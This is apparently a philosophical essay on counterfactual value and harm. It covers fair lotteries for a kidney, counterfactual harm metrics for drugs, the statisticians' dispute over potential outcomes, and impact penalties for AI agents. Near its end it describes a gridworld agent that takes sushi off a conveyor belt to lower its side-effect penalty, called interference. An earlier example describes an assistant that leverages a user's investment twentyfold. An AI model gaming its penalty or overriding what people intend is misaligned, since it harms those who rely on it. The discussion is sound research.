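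An elementary possibility is now a pair of worlds instead of a single one. One member of the pair is the actual world, and the other is the world that would be actual under some supposition. Take the supposition that the coin lands tails, and consider the cases where it actually lands heads. Someone who cares about fairness, and doesn't mind which patient lives, might assign these utilities:

| What actually happens | If tails, Ann would have got it | If tails, Bob would have got it |
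|---|---|---|
| Heads, and Ann gets it | 8 | 10 |
| Heads, and Bob gets it | 10 | 8 |

Rows represent factual propositions, and columns represent conditionals. "The coin lands heads and Ann gets the kidney" is true everywhere in the upper row, whatever would have happened on tails. "If the coin had landed tails, Bob would have got the kidney" is true everywhere in the right-hand column. A model with more suppositions uses longer lists of worlds instead of pairs, with one world for each supposition.

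Each cell also has a probability p, which measures how confident the agent is in that combination of what is and what would have been. The desirability of any proposition X is the average utility of its cells, weighted by their probabilities:

Des(X) = Σ u(ω) × p(ω) / Prob(X),

where ω runs over the cells in which X is true. Suppose you know that the coin landed heads and that Ann got the kidney, but you think it equally likely that the hospital would have ignored tails. The desirability of what happened is then

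½ × 10 + ½ × 8 = 9.

This rises to 10 if you learn that the hospital would have respected tails, and falls to 8 if you learn that it would not have. So learning what would have happened can be good news about something that is already over.

Before the toss, the lottery has two possible results. Either Ann gets the kidney and Bob would have had it on tails, or Bob gets it and Ann would have had it on heads. Both are worth 10, so

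Des(L) = ½ × 10 + ½ × 10 = 10.

Picking Ann however the coin lands is worth 8, and so is picking Bob. The lottery's value is still an average of the values of its outcomes, so it can't exceed the best of them, but those outcomes are better than what the hospital gets by picking someone outright. The same reasoning applies to Allais's choices, because winning nothing after a risky choice is worse if the safe choice would have guaranteed a prize.

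The mathematician Ethan Bolker had proved which preferences Jeffrey's formula can represent. His proof also applies to sets of pairs, because they obey the same logic as sets of single worlds, so the preference for the lottery is coherent. But the proof can't show why anyone should have that preference, since the 8 and the 10 are inputs. Bradley and Stefánsson admit in a footnote that a full explanation would have to include why counterfactuals can have moral value, which they don't attempt to show. They answer the question they put to Broome, what makes the lottery fair, but leave open why its fairness should be worth two units.

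### The weighted coin

These numbers have an awkward consequence. Suppose someone has weighted the coin so that it lands heads 99 times in a hundred, and heads still means Ann. When she gets the kidney, it remains true that Bob would have got it if the coin had landed tails. The weighted lottery is therefore worth

0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 10 = 10,

exactly as much as the fair one. Hardly anyone who cares about fairness would accept this. An agent can avoid it by including the weight of the coin in her description of each world and giving weighted coins a lower utility. But then the counterfactual no longer explains her preference by itself.

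Bradley and Stefánsson's later account fits this case better. They propose that people value objective chances, and that a half chance of the kidney is worth more than half as much as the kidney. Suppose, for illustration, that a chance c is worth √c to a patient, and that the hospital adds up these values across patients. Picking Ann is then worth 1, the weighted coin is worth √0.99 + √0.01, or about 1.09, and the fair coin is worth √0.5 + √0.5, or about 1.41. Most people would expect this order.

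The account also solves the puzzle of why, if tossing is fairer than picking, the hospital shouldn't toss again after the coin lands heads. If heads led to another toss and tails didn't, Bob's overall chance would be three-quarters and Ann's only one-quarter. Bradley and Stefánsson think the equal chances benefited both patients, that this benefit lasts after the toss, and that the hospital would destroy it by ignoring the result.

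They find no such lasting benefit in Allais's case. If someone who fears regret learns before choosing that her ticket is between 1 and 11, L4 guarantees her a million just as L2 does. They think she should then take the guaranteed million, whether it comes from L2 or L4. She can still prefer L3 if she has to choose before learning anything, because L4 doesn't yet guarantee her anything.

Van Fraassen would have to replace these chances with the probabilities of a theory he accepts, as he does for other gambles. This is easy for a coin, but he finds it harder to replace another part of the original model, the world that would have been actual if the coin had landed tails.

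### The other world in each pair

*Counterfactual Desirability* treats the other world as part of a formal model and doesn't say what in reality, if anything, determines which world it is. Stefánsson (2017), in *Counterfactual Skepticism and Multidimensional Semantics*, later argued that counterfacts determine it and that they are part of the fundamental structure of reality. He wants it to be true that a plate would have fallen to the floor if someone had dropped it, although physics leaves a tiny chance that it would have flown off sideways. He grants that nobody can observe a counterfact, but he thinks we can have evidence for one. If we have watched many similar plates fall, we should think it very likely that this one would have fallen. He also allows that someone could use the formal model without believing in counterfacts, by treating the other worlds as a convenient way to represent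 a person's hypothetical beliefs.

The kidney case gives counterfacts less support than it may seem to. If the hospital has a rule that tails means Bob, and its staff follow its rules, then "Bob would have got the kidney if the coin had landed tails" follows from the rule. In the same way, the woman who spun the wheel and lost could say that she would have had $20 if she had declined. Counterfacts matter only where the actual facts leave the answer open. Suppose the hospital picks Ann and never tosses a coin. According to a counterfactist, there is a fact about whether Bob would have won the toss, and so about whether a lottery would have saved his life. But people who think the hospital treated Bob unfairly don't need to know that fact, because their objection is that there was no lottery.

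Someone who denies modal facts can treat the other world as part of an agent's model, treat it as representing an actual feature of the procedure, or conclude that it doesn't affect value.

Suppose the coin lands heads and Ann gets the kidney, but the clerk is her cousin and had already decided to give it to her whatever the coin showed. Bob's sister doesn't know this and values the outcome at 10. On van Fraassen's view she has made an ordinary mistake, because one of the things she holds fixed, that the clerk is honest, is false.

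Suppose two people know all about the clerk. One holds his resolve fixed, concludes that Ann would have got the kidney on tails too, and values the outcome at 8. The other holds fixed how strictly the hospital supervises its clerks, concludes that the clerk would have lost his nerve, and values the outcome at 10. A counterfactist thinks that at least one of them is wrong about what would have happened. On the model-relative reading, neither is wrong, because they agree about everything that happened and there is no further fact about what would have happened.

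This suits the formal theory, in which the probabilities and utilities describe an agent's attitudes. Bradley and Stefánsson claim only that preferring the lottery is rationally permissible, and they don't think it is required. It also suits a hospital that is still designing its lottery and can choose and test a model of how clerks behave. But it doesn't comfort Bob's sister, who wants to know whether her brother had a fair chance and won't accept that the answer depends on what people hold fixed. Her purpose in asking may determine what to hold fixed. If she is deciding whether to report the clerk, she should hold the clerk's resolve fixed. But that settles only what she should do about the clerk, not how bad it was for Bob to die in this way.

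A better account is that Bob's sister cares about the procedure itself. In a fair lottery, the coin is evenly weighted, somebody has announced the rule beforehand, and the clerk intends to follow it. These are all actual features of what the hospital does, and requiring all three gives the right verdicts. The weighted coin is unfair because of its weight, the cousin is unfair because he doesn't intend to follow the rule, and tossing again would break the announced rule.

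An evenly weighted coin has no moral importance in itself, so this account must explain why anyone should value the procedure. Bradley and Stefánsson offer a reason when they call equal chances a natural way of ensuring impartiality. A hospital that uses the coin doesn't act on a preference for Ann, which is a fact about what the hospital does and something Bob's family could plausibly care about.

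A different kind of lottery supports this answer. Suppose the hospital gives the kidney to Ann if the millionth decimal digit of π is even and to Bob if it is odd, and nobody there knows the digit. Many people would probably find this as fair as a coin toss. But if the digit is even, it couldn't have been odd, so Bob never had an objective chance, and the model of world pairs has no world where the digit is odd. A realist may reply that the hospital could have chosen another digit, and then Bob might have lived. But a hospital that simply picks Ann could also have picked Bob, and nobody thinks that makes its choice fair. The digit and the coin are alike in that nobody uses either to favour a patient.

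People also draw straws and roll dice, and these procedures share no single physical property. As with the warm friend and the dutiful one, we group them partly by an accepted theory, in this case about how favouritism works and which procedures prevent it. So the occurrent-property reading again needs some help from the model-relative one.

Stefánsson (2016), in *Desirability of Conditionals*, concludes that the desirability of a counterfactual can't be reduced to the desirability of factual propositions. The table above seems to support this, because each row spans both columns, so knowing who got the kidney doesn't settle who would have got it on tails. But the rows mention only the toss and the patient. If a row also described the coin, the rule and the clerk's intentions, an accepted theory of how clerks behave would usually rule out one of the columns. Stefánsson allows that a user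 of the model can add a constraint tying what would have happened to the actual facts, although he prefers not to.

### Whether only the actual world matters

Ethical actualists think that only what actually happens matters, so the other world has no value to contribute. The economist Paul Samuelson argued along these lines for a form of separability in 1952. A coin can't land both heads and tails, so he saw no reason why your choice between two prizes for heads should be "contaminated" by your choice between two prizes for tails. Broome thinks this creates at least a presumption in favour of separability, and asks how an event that never occurs could affect the value of one that does. *Fair Chance and Modal Consequentialism* (Stefánsson 2015) defends the opposite view, that the value of actual outcomes often depends on what could have been.

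On the strictest version of actualism, only who gets the kidney counts, so the 8s and 10s in the table become a single number. A strict actualist can still recommend lotteries for their effects, such as less bribery or less bitterness among relatives. But if nobody will ever find out how the hospital chose, she has to be indifferent to the method, although most people are not.

Bradley and Stefánsson reply that actualism doesn't imply separability, as Samuelson thought it did. Suppose a prize is in one of two boxes, and an actualist is about to open the left one. Someone tells her that if she opened the right one, she would find the prize. She should care about this, because it means the left box is empty. What she would find in one box bears on what she would find in the other, so she can't evaluate the two separately. Someone can also accept separability and reject actualism. For example,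 they might be glad that Bob would have got the kidney on tails, and equally glad of it whoever gets the kidney on heads.

They then prove what expected utility theory requires in their framework. They assume that if the coin really lands tails, the world that would be actual on tails is just the actual world. Let X be a fact, and let Y be what would be the case under some supposition that X rules out. Desirabilities are expected utilities exactly when both of these hold for every such X and Y:

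Des(X and Y) = Des(X)

Prob(X and Y) = Prob(X) × Prob(Y)

The equation for desirability expresses a strong form of actualism, on which what would have been the case makes no difference once X is given. The equation for probability makes what happens independent of what would have happened. This is very implausible, because if you open the left box and find it empty, you can be certain that you would have won by opening the right box. Bradley and Stefánsson conclude that rational people needn't maximise expected utility.

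The strong form of actualism can also fail for ordinary reasons. Suppose you eat at one restaurant and then hear that if you had gone to another with the same owner, you would have found a filthy kitchen. Your meal now seems a worse prospect, because it probably came from a filthy kitchen too.

This is a good reply to anyone who relies on Samuelson's remark to defend expected utility theory, but it doesn't answer Broome's question. In the box and restaurant examples, the counterfactual matters because it is evidence about something actual, and an actualist can agree with that. But Bob's lost chance is supposed to matter even to someone who already knows all the actual facts.

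Bradley and Stefánsson also describe a weaker form of actualism, on which the utility of a pair depends only on its actual world. In symbols, where w is the actual world and v is the one that would have been,

u(w, v) = u(w).

They accept that this can hold if the description of w includes everything that matters. For example, if you regret eating at home because you would have had a better meal out, the description includes your regret. They regard the principle as a rule for describing worlds in enough detail, and don't expect it to hold in every model.

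An actualist can easily take regret into account, since it is an actual feeling. If she takes a pill that prevents regret, she no longer has that reason to avoid L1. Someone who takes the pill and still insists on L2 may simply dislike risk, so Allais's choices are weak evidence that people value the counterfactual itself.

The description can also include fairness, as Broome proposed, and someone who denies modal facts can say that fairness consists in the coin, the announced rule and the clerk's intentions. She can then prefer the lottery while agreeing with Broome that nothing unreal affects the value of what is real. To show that she has left something out, a critic would need two histories that match in every actual respect, including what everyone at the hospital intended, but differ in whether Bob would have lived if the coin had landed tails. A counterfactist can believe in such histories,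 but everyone at the hospital acts the same way in both, and it is hard to see why Bob's family should care which one they are in.

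## Two treatments with the same survival rate: counterfactual harm

Without treatment, a certain disease kills half of the people who catch it. Of the two drugs for it, the mild one cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. The strong one cures 80 per cent of patients and kills the other 20 per cent through an allergic reaction that nobody can foresee. So 80 per cent of patients survive with either drug.

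The example comes from *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson 2022), though the drug names do not. They say that doctors systematically prefer the mild drug. Nobody who dies after taking it would have lived without it, but some of the patients who die after taking the strong drug would have lived without it. They cite no evidence that doctors have this preference, though it is easy to share. In the kidney case, Bob's family could object to how the hospital chose. Here the objection to the strong drug seems to be entirely about what would otherwise have happened to the patients who died.

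### Putting a number on harm

On the most widely accepted account of harm, the counterfactual comparative account, an event harms someone if and only if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. The size of the harm is how much better off she would have been. An event benefits her if she would have been worse off without it. The account explains how death can harm a person who no longer feels anything. Peet and Pitcovski argue that chancy physics would make its verdicts wildly indeterminate, but they think no rival account can deal with harms of this kind.

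Richens and colleagues give a quantitative version. They use a structural causal model, in which an equation for each variable determines its value from its direct causes and a noise variable, which stands for whatever the model leaves out. The model also gives the probabilities of the noise values. Suppose a patient dies after taking the strong drug. To calculate what would have happened without it, we infer from his death which noise values he probably had. We then replace the doctor's choice with "no drug", keep those noise values, and solve the equations again.

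This closely resembles van Fraassen's account of "would". The speaker holds the equations and the noise values fixed, and the patient's survival follows from these and the supposition that he took no drug.

To measure harm we also need a default action to compare with, such as giving no drug. Write a for the actual action, y for the actual outcome, ā for the default action, and U for how good things are for the patient. The harm is then

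h(a, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, y) × max{0, U(ā, y*) − U(a, y)}.

The sum runs over every outcome y* the default action might have had, with each outcome weighted by its probability given what actually happened. The "max" leaves out cases where the default would have been no better. The benefit b is the same sum with the two utilities swapped.

Richens and colleagues prove that, on average,

benefit − harm = expected utility of a − expected utility of ā.

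The proof is short. For any one patient, benefit minus harm is simply the difference between his two utilities, and the average of a difference is the difference of the averages. Someone who maximises expected utility is therefore indifferent to extra harm as long as it comes with an equal amount of extra benefit. To represent a person who isn't indifferent, they subtract a penalty:

V = U − λh.

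V is the harm-penalised utility, and λ is the degree of harm aversion. When λ = 1, two units of extra benefit offset each unit of extra harm.

One of their examples shows why someone might want such a penalty. Alice has invested $80 in the stock market and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, cancel it and give her back the $80, or make a trade that adds $10 whatever the market does. An assistant that maximises her expected return will multiply the investment by 20, so she loses $2,000 if she would otherwise have lost $100. One that penalises the variance of her return never makes the $10 trade, and it cancels the investment if it is risk-averse enough. But an assistant that penalises harm, measured against leaving her investment alone, will make the $10 trade if λ is high enough.

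Van Fraassen can accept all of this. If the market falls, what Alice would have had without the assistant follows from actual share prices, as long as her money was too little to move them. It is like a bet you turned down on a coin that somebody else tossed anyway. The two drugs are a harder case because there is no such record of how a patient who died would have done without treatment.

Richens and colleagues also apply their method to real data on aripiprazole, a drug for schizoaffective disorder. They use a statistical model, fitted by other researchers to randomised trials, that predicts how much a patient's symptoms improve at each daily dose. The average improvement is greatest at 19.3 mg. With a zero dose as the default and λ = 100, the best dose falls to 17.3 mg. They find that a dose below the peak can cut expected harm by 90 per cent while reducing the improvement by only 2 per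 cent, and that halving the harm reduces the improvement by only 0.2 per cent.

The percentages are large, but the harm was tiny to begin with. With the published parameters, expected harm at 19.3 mg is about 0.005 points on the symptom scale, while the average improvement is about 10.4 points. This figure also depends on an assumption about individual patients. The model includes noise that is the same for a given patient at every dose, so it cancels when we compare the patient's outcomes on and off the drug. If the noise were drawn separately for each dose, the spread of outcomes at every dose would be the same, but the expected harm would be larger. A trial that gives each patient one dose can't distinguish these two possibilities.

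### What the survival rates leave open

The same problem arises for the mild and strong drugs. Richens and colleagues assume that patients differ in three hidden, independent ways. Half are robust and will recover without treatment, 40 per cent are resistant to the mild drug, and 20 per cent are allergic to the strong one. Patients on the mild drug survive if they are robust or not resistant, and patients on the strong drug survive if they aren't allergic.

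The default is no treatment, and utility is 1 for survival and 0 for death. The mild drug's expected harm is then 0, because every robust patient survives on it. The strong drug harms patients who are both robust and allergic, so its expected harm is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

Now suppose we know only that 50 per cent survive untreated and 80 per cent survive on some drug. Let h be the proportion of patients who would survive only without the drug, b the proportion who would survive only with it, and s the proportion who would survive either way. Then

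b + s = 0.8 and h + s = 0.5,

so b − h = 0.3. The benefit is always 0.3 greater than the harm, as the theorem requires. The harm can't be more than 0.2, because only 20 per cent of patients die on the drug. Any value from 0 to 0.2 is possible, since we can set s = 0.5 − h and b = 0.3 + h, and let the remaining 0.2 − h die either way. Here are three of the possibilities, for a hundred patients:

| | h = 0 (their model of the mild drug) | h = 0.1 (their model of the strong drug) | h = 0.2 (the maximum) |
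|---|---|---|---|
| Survive either way | 50 | 40 | 30 |
| Survive only with the drug | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| Survive only without it | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Die either way | 20 | 10 | 0 |

Every column gives the same survival rates. But in the first column, none of the patients who actually die on the drug would have lived without it, while in the last, all of them would have.

Knowing that the strong drug kills by an allergic reaction isn't enough to determine its harm either. The figure of 0.1 depends on allergic patients being as likely to be robust as anyone else. The harm would be 0 if allergic patients were never robust, because the disease would have killed them all anyway, and 0.2 if they were always robust.

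The drugs' ranking under the harm penalty therefore depends on the chosen models. With λ = 1 and the paper's models, the mild drug scores 0.8 and the strong drug scores 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. A statistician with only the survival rates could just as well assign a harm of 0.2 to the mild drug and 0 to the strong one, giving scores of 0.6 and 0.8.

Richens and colleagues are aware that we often don't know the right model. In that case, they suggest using the largest harm compatible with the data, so that the penalty is never too small. But that is 0.2 for both drugs, so the drugs tie again and the doctor's preference disappears.

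They also prove a more general result, which they find alarming. Call an action strictly harmful if another available action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. Suppose we train a machine to pursue any objective that depends only on circumstances, actions and outcomes. Under mild assumptions, some change in its environment could lead it to choose strictly harmful actions, even if we retrain it. The proof constructs environments in which every action has the same outcome statistics but the harms differ. Since the objective scores actions the same way in all these environments, it must allow a strictly harmful action in at least one of them.

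Someone who denies modal facts will find this less alarming. If two environments produce the same outcomes at the same rates whatever anyone does, she will ask what makes one more harmful than the other. Sometimes there is an answer, because the environments may differ in ways the outcome statistics don't measure.

### What the doctor's preference could be about

The two drugs do seem to differ in such a way. A patient who dies of an allergic reaction might have a swollen throat and a sudden fall in blood pressure, and a pathologist could probably distinguish his death from one caused by the disease. For van Fraassen, "the drug killed him" is still a claim we make using a model, but the reaction is an actual event. So on the occurrent-property reading, the doctor prefers the mild drug because she doesn't want her patients to die of allergic reactions to something she gave them.

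This explains her preference, but it gives a different count from the formula for harm. Of every hundred patients on the strong drug, 20 die of the reaction. In the paper's model, only ten of them would have lived without the drug, and the disease would have killed the other ten. A doctor who doesn't want to kill her patients presumably minds all 20 deaths.

Philosophers call this the problem of preemption. In one version, Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. Bob would have lost his clubs anyway, so on the simple comparative account Alice hasn't harmed him. Richens and colleagues deal with this by measuring harm along only some of the causal paths in a model. They hold fixed that Eve didn't steal anything, so Bob would have kept his clubs if Alice had left them alone. With a more detailed model of the strong drug, we could also hold fixed that the disease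 didn't kill the allergic patients, and all 20 would count as harmed.

Richens and colleagues admit that the model doesn't determine which paths to count. If Alice steals a dollar from Bob and so prevents Eve from stealing two, most people think Alice harmed him. If Alice shoots Bob dead to spare him from being tortured to death by Eve, some philosophers think she didn't harm him. The two cases have the same causal model with different labels. They conclude that there are different kinds of harm, and that "did Alice harm Bob?" is ambiguous until we say which kind we mean. This fits van Fraassen's view that different purposes call for holding different things fixed.

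Now change the example so that the strong drug kills by damaging the same organ as the disease, and no examination can distinguish the deaths. The doctor can no longer object to a particular kind of death. But there may still be a relevant difference between patients before treatment. Suppose that robust patients turn out to have some protein in their blood. On the authors' model, untreated robust patients all survive, and the strong drug reduces their survival rate to 80 per cent. Patients who aren't robust all die untreated, and the strong drug raises their survival rate to 80 per cent. If doctors tested everyone and gave the strong drug only to patients who weren't robust, the overall survival rate would be

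0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9.

The test wouldn't improve results with the mild drug, because robust patients survive on it anyway. So once the test exists, the strong drug is the better choice, and the extra survivors are the patients who counted as harmed under the model. Before anyone has found the protein, a researcher can treat the harm of 0.1 as a guess that there is something to look for. She could reasonably care about it for that reason, whatever she thinks about modal facts.

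But untreated recovery may be a matter of chance, with nothing in the patient's body settling it in advance. In that case, the value the model gives each patient for "robust" doesn't describe anything about him, and represents only how he would have done if nobody had treated him. The variable then stands for a counterfact, which the model simply assumes exists for every patient.

In that case, if the deaths also look alike, I don't think someone who denies modal facts can justify preferring the mild drug. Both drugs save the same number of people, and the other patients die in the same way. Choosing the mild drug would avoid only a harm that exists in some models but not in others that fit the facts equally well. A realist may find this cold, because the widow of a man who died on the strong drug wants to know whether he would have lived without it, and the realist thinks her question has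 an answer even if nobody can discover it. But both the realist and the person who denies modal facts can tell her only that he had a 50% chance of surviving without the drug and an 80% chance with it.

### The dispute among statisticians

Statisticians have long disagreed about these quantities. Many describe a patient by two "potential outcomes", one with treatment and one without, and suppose that he has both before anyone decides whether to treat him. Philip Dawid challenged this idea in 2000, arguing that statisticians don't need potential outcomes to study causes because ordinary decision theory is enough.

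Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, return to the argument in response to Judea Pearl and his collaborators. Mueller and Pearl had proposed choosing whom to treat by the probability that a patient would recover only if treated, and the probability that they would recover only if untreated. Dawid and Senn call this approach "dangerously misguided". They think that unless the universe is completely deterministic, it makes no sense to say that a patient has both potential outcomes in advance. Even if it is, they say, it is hard to allow for a doctor who chooses freely, or for events after the treatment. And since our predictions can only use the information we have, they see no point in imagining what we could do with more.

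In an interview, *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), Dawid also called Pearl's use of counterfactuals to decide whom to treat "utterly meaningless". This goes further than van Fraassen needs to. For van Fraassen, "The strong drug's harm is at most 0.2" has a clear enough meaning, since it is true on every model that fits the survival rates. He should object only if someone picks one of those models and claims that it gives the true harm.

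Dawid and Senn's simplest objection is ethical. If doctors always choose the treatment with the higher recovery rate among patients with the same known characteristics, they maximise the number of recoveries, so any method that sometimes recommends something else will lead to fewer. Suppose a doctor uses the harm-penalised utility with λ = 4, and only the strong drug is available. On the paper's model, giving the drug scores 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, and giving nothing scores 0.5. If she follows the score, she will leave her patients untreated, and 30 more of every hundred will die. Someone who thinks killing is much worse than letting die might accept this, but she should know that the score depends on a number that the survival rates don't determine.

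Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, examine the principle "first, do no harm". Withholding a drug from someone it would kill saves a life, and so does giving it to someone it would save. These two decisions look equally good, so someone who thinks avoiding harm matters more than saving lives has to treat errors of action as worse than errors of omission. If she weighs the two errors equally, the unknown proportions of patients the drug would kill and would save cancel out, and a trial provides all the information she needs. These counterfactual proportions affect her decision only if she weighs the errors unequally.

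They also point out that medical ethics doesn't usually work this way when outcomes are uncertain. Doctors who impose risks on patients have to meet a standard of due care, and an accepted treatment can meet it even if it kills some patients who would have lived without it. Sarvet and Stensrud therefore define interventionist harm, which a doctor causes when she gives a patient a treatment whose expected result, for people with his known relevant features, is worse than that of not treating them. The strong drug causes no harm of this kind while nobody can tell who is robust, but giving it to a robust patient does once a blood test can identify him.

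This definition suits van Fraassen well. It compares an accepted theory's predictions for two options, and researchers can check both predictions by giving the drug to some patients with those features and withholding it from others. But the widow can't use it to get an answer about her husband in particular.

### Better data, and its limits

In reply to the complaint that nobody can measure harm, Mueller and Pearl show that combining a trial with records of what happens when patients choose for themselves can narrow the range of possible values. Sarvet and Stensrud explain why. Suppose, for example, that half of all patients choose the strong drug when they are free to decide and half decline it. Twenty per cent of those who choose it die, but only 4 per cent of those who decline it do, perhaps because many of them feel they are already getting better.

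In the trial, doctors assign the drug at random and 20 per cent of treated patients die. That figure is an average over people who would have chosen the drug and people who would have declined it. The records give 20 per cent for the choosers, so the decliners must also have a death rate of 20 per cent when they receive the drug. This means that the drug raises their death rate from 4 to 20 per cent. Since they are half of all patients, the harm is at least

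0.5 × (0.20 − 0.04) = 0.08.

The upper limit falls too. Half of all patients die untreated but only 4 per cent of the decliners do, so 96 per cent of the choosers would die if they went untreated. At most 4 per cent of choosers could therefore survive only without the drug. For decliners the figure is at most 20 per cent, because no more than that die on the drug. So the harm is at most

0.5 × 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.12.

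The possible range has narrowed from 0–0.2 to 0.08–0.12, a discovery made entirely from actual outcomes. The narrower range depends on both sets of patients coming from the same population, and on the drug working the same way whether patients choose it or receive it at random. Dawid and Senn doubt that the conditions for this kind of analysis will hold in practice.

Even if they do hold, we can use the result without individual counterfactuals. As Sarvet and Stensrud note, a patient's preference is itself a relevant feature, and doctors can ask about it. Patients who would decline the strong drug do better without it on average, so doctors should let them decline. This rule uses an actual property of each patient and would save lives, and knowing the narrower range for the harm would not improve it.

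Ilya Shpitser and Pearl concede in *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (2012) that no experiment can reveal what proportion of deaths among treated patients would have been avoided without the treatment, because nobody can both treat and not treat the same person. Statisticians can get an exact answer by adding an assumption such as monotonicity. For a drug, monotonicity would mean that it never kills anyone who would have survived without it, so adding this assumption amounts to assuming that the harm is zero.

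Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, study software that gives an expert a short list of possible answers, such as diagnoses, and requires her to choose one of them. The software harms a patient if she would have been right on her own and is wrong with the list. They assume that if two lists both contain the right answer, an expert who would pick it from the longer list would also pick it from the shorter one. Under this assumption, the harm occurs exactly when she would have been right on her own and the right answer isn't on the list. They warn that nobody can verify this assumption. A weaker assumption, that experts succeed at least as *often* with the shorter list, can be tested, but it gives only a range for the harm.

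Part of this harm raises no difficulty for van Fraassen. If an expert gives the right answer on her own and the list doesn't include it, she couldn't have given it under the software's rules. This follows from the list and the rules, much as it followed from the hospital's rule that Bob would get the kidney on tails. The difficult cases are those where the right answer is on the list but another answer might still have distracted her.

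Experimenters can measure some quantities that sound counterfactual. Raghavan and Bareinboim asked in 2025 which of these can be sampled by physical means, and *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) summarises their approach. When a cause has several effects, an experimenter can sometimes send one value of the cause to one effect while the others receive the original value. A placebo does something similar, since the patient believes he is having treatment while his body receives none. Experimenters can use a trial to answer "How would he feel if he believed he had taken the drug but hadn't?" for actual patients on average, even though it sounds like a question about another world. This extends the actual-trials reading further than one might expect, but it doesn't help with the two drugs, because the same body would have to respond both to the drug and to its absence.

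Computer simulations are the main exception, as Richens and colleagues mention. A programmer who knows the noise values can rerun a simulation with the same noise and a different action. Both runs actually happen, so she can compare them directly. But her answer is exact only for the simulated patient, and applying it to a real patient means trusting the model.

Despite these limitations, researchers are building counterfactual harm into methods for making decisions. *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) aims to keep the probability of harming the next patient below a chosen limit, by detecting the patients whom treatment could harm and leaving them untreated. If doctors can't detect these patients, such a limit can lower the overall survival rate. Suppose we know only the strong drug's survival rates and want to guarantee a harm of no more than 0.05.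 Since the harm of treating everyone could be 0.2, we can treat only a quarter of the patients, chosen at random. The overall survival rate is then 57.5 per cent, compared with 80 per cent if we treated everyone.

*Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument* (2025) repeats that even a trial leaves the joint distribution of the two potential outcomes unknown. The interventionist definition avoids this problem because it doesn't use that distribution. *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions* (2026) is more accommodating. It lets users choose among restrictions on the unknown dependence between outcomes, which at least makes it clear that they are choosing a model.

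### Harm compared with what?

So far the default has been to give no drug. But the 2025 paper compares a new treatment with the existing standard of care, and this makes a surprising difference. Suppose that the strong drug is the standard treatment. On the authors' own model, 20 per cent of patients would die on the mild drug, and 80 per cent of those would have survived on the strong one. The mild drug's harm is therefore

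0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16,

and the strong drug's harm is 0, because no action is harmful compared with itself. If the mild drug is the standard treatment, these figures are reversed. A harm-averse doctor will then prefer whichever drug her hospital already uses, although nothing about the drugs or the patients has changed.

*Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions* compares a policy with the one already in force, which may itself be partly random. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares an action with one that does worse on average, and examines how many people would still have been better off with the worse one.

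Richens and colleagues treat the default as part of the question, so the person asking has to supply it. If Alice doesn't give Bob a set of golf clubs, she hasn't harmed him, because nobody expected her to. But if she works in a golf shop and Bob has already paid for the clubs, keeping them harms him. A passer-by who leaves a sick man untreated fails to benefit him, while a doctor who was required to treat him harms him by doing the same. In these cases actual facts, such as Bob's payment and the doctor's duties, suggest which default to use.

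Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, replace the default action with a default *utility*, a level of well-being with which to compare the actual outcome. Roughly, an action harms someone if it causes her to end up below that level when an alternative would have led to something better. Their definition of causation lets us hold some of the actual facts fixed while we vary the action. Richens and colleagues object that a later, quantitative version of this account implies that the mild drug is harmful, because some of the patients who die on it would have lived on the strong one. Whether this is a mistake depends on whether patients are entitled to the treatment that is best for them or only to one that is no worse than no treatment.

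Beckers and colleagues accept that people will disagree about the default, and count it as an advantage of their definition that it makes the disagreement explicit. In one of their examples, a self-driving car finds a stationary car in its path. It will crash in eight seconds, but Bob, who is in the driver's seat, needs ten seconds to take over. The self-driving car steers into the safety fence, and Bob is injured. He would have been injured much more severely if it had done nothing, so by that comparison it benefited him. Bob says that if it had alerted him, he would have swerved round the obstacle and escaped unhurt. His complaint depends on comparing what happened with what would have happened if he had been alerted, and on a claim about what he would have managed to do in eight seconds.

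In another of their examples, a hospital uses a system that finds brain tumours in scans more accurately than human doctors do. It misses one patient's operable tumour, and the patient dies. The family says that the hospital harmed him, because a human doctor would have found the tumour. The hospital may answer that using the system was the best policy, and that the only fair comparison is with outcomes that could have occurred under that policy. Beckers and colleagues suppose that both sides accept the counterfactual that the patient would probably have lived if a human doctor had read his scan. The two sides still have to settle whether the hospital owed him a reading by a human doctor.

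## The vase on the conveyor belt: penalties for impact on the world

If a robot is rewarded only for carrying a box across a room quickly, it will knock over a vase in its way. Its programmers can add a rule about vases, but they can't list everything else it should leave alone. Some researchers have therefore tried a general rule, under which the robot loses points for changing the world more than its task requires. They then have to decide what to compare the outcome with, as the family and the hospital do in the tumour case.

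Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, tested several answers on reinforcement learning agents, which are programs that learn by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. At each step their agent received

r − β × d(s; s′).

Here r is the reward for the task, s is the state of the world after the agent's action, and s′ is a baseline state. The function d measures how far s deviates from s′, and β is the weight given to that deviation. With a suitable β, the penalty for breaking a vase outweighs the few seconds gained by walking through it. The penalty for breaking eggs doesn't outweigh the reward for making an omelette, which a ban on irreversible changes would forbid.

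### Three baselines

If the baseline is the state of the world when the agent started work, which is the obvious choice, the agent can have a reason to prevent changes that would have happened without it. Krakovna and colleagues show this with a gridworld, a tiny simulated world made of squares. In their sushi restaurant, a conveyor belt carries a dish one square further after each of the agent's actions. If the dish reaches the end, a hungry customer eats it. The agent earns its reward by reaching a certain square, and it can get there just as fast whether or not it takes the dish off the belt on the way. But once the customer has eaten the sushi, nothing can restore the starting state, so the agent can reduce its penalty by taking the dish off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference.

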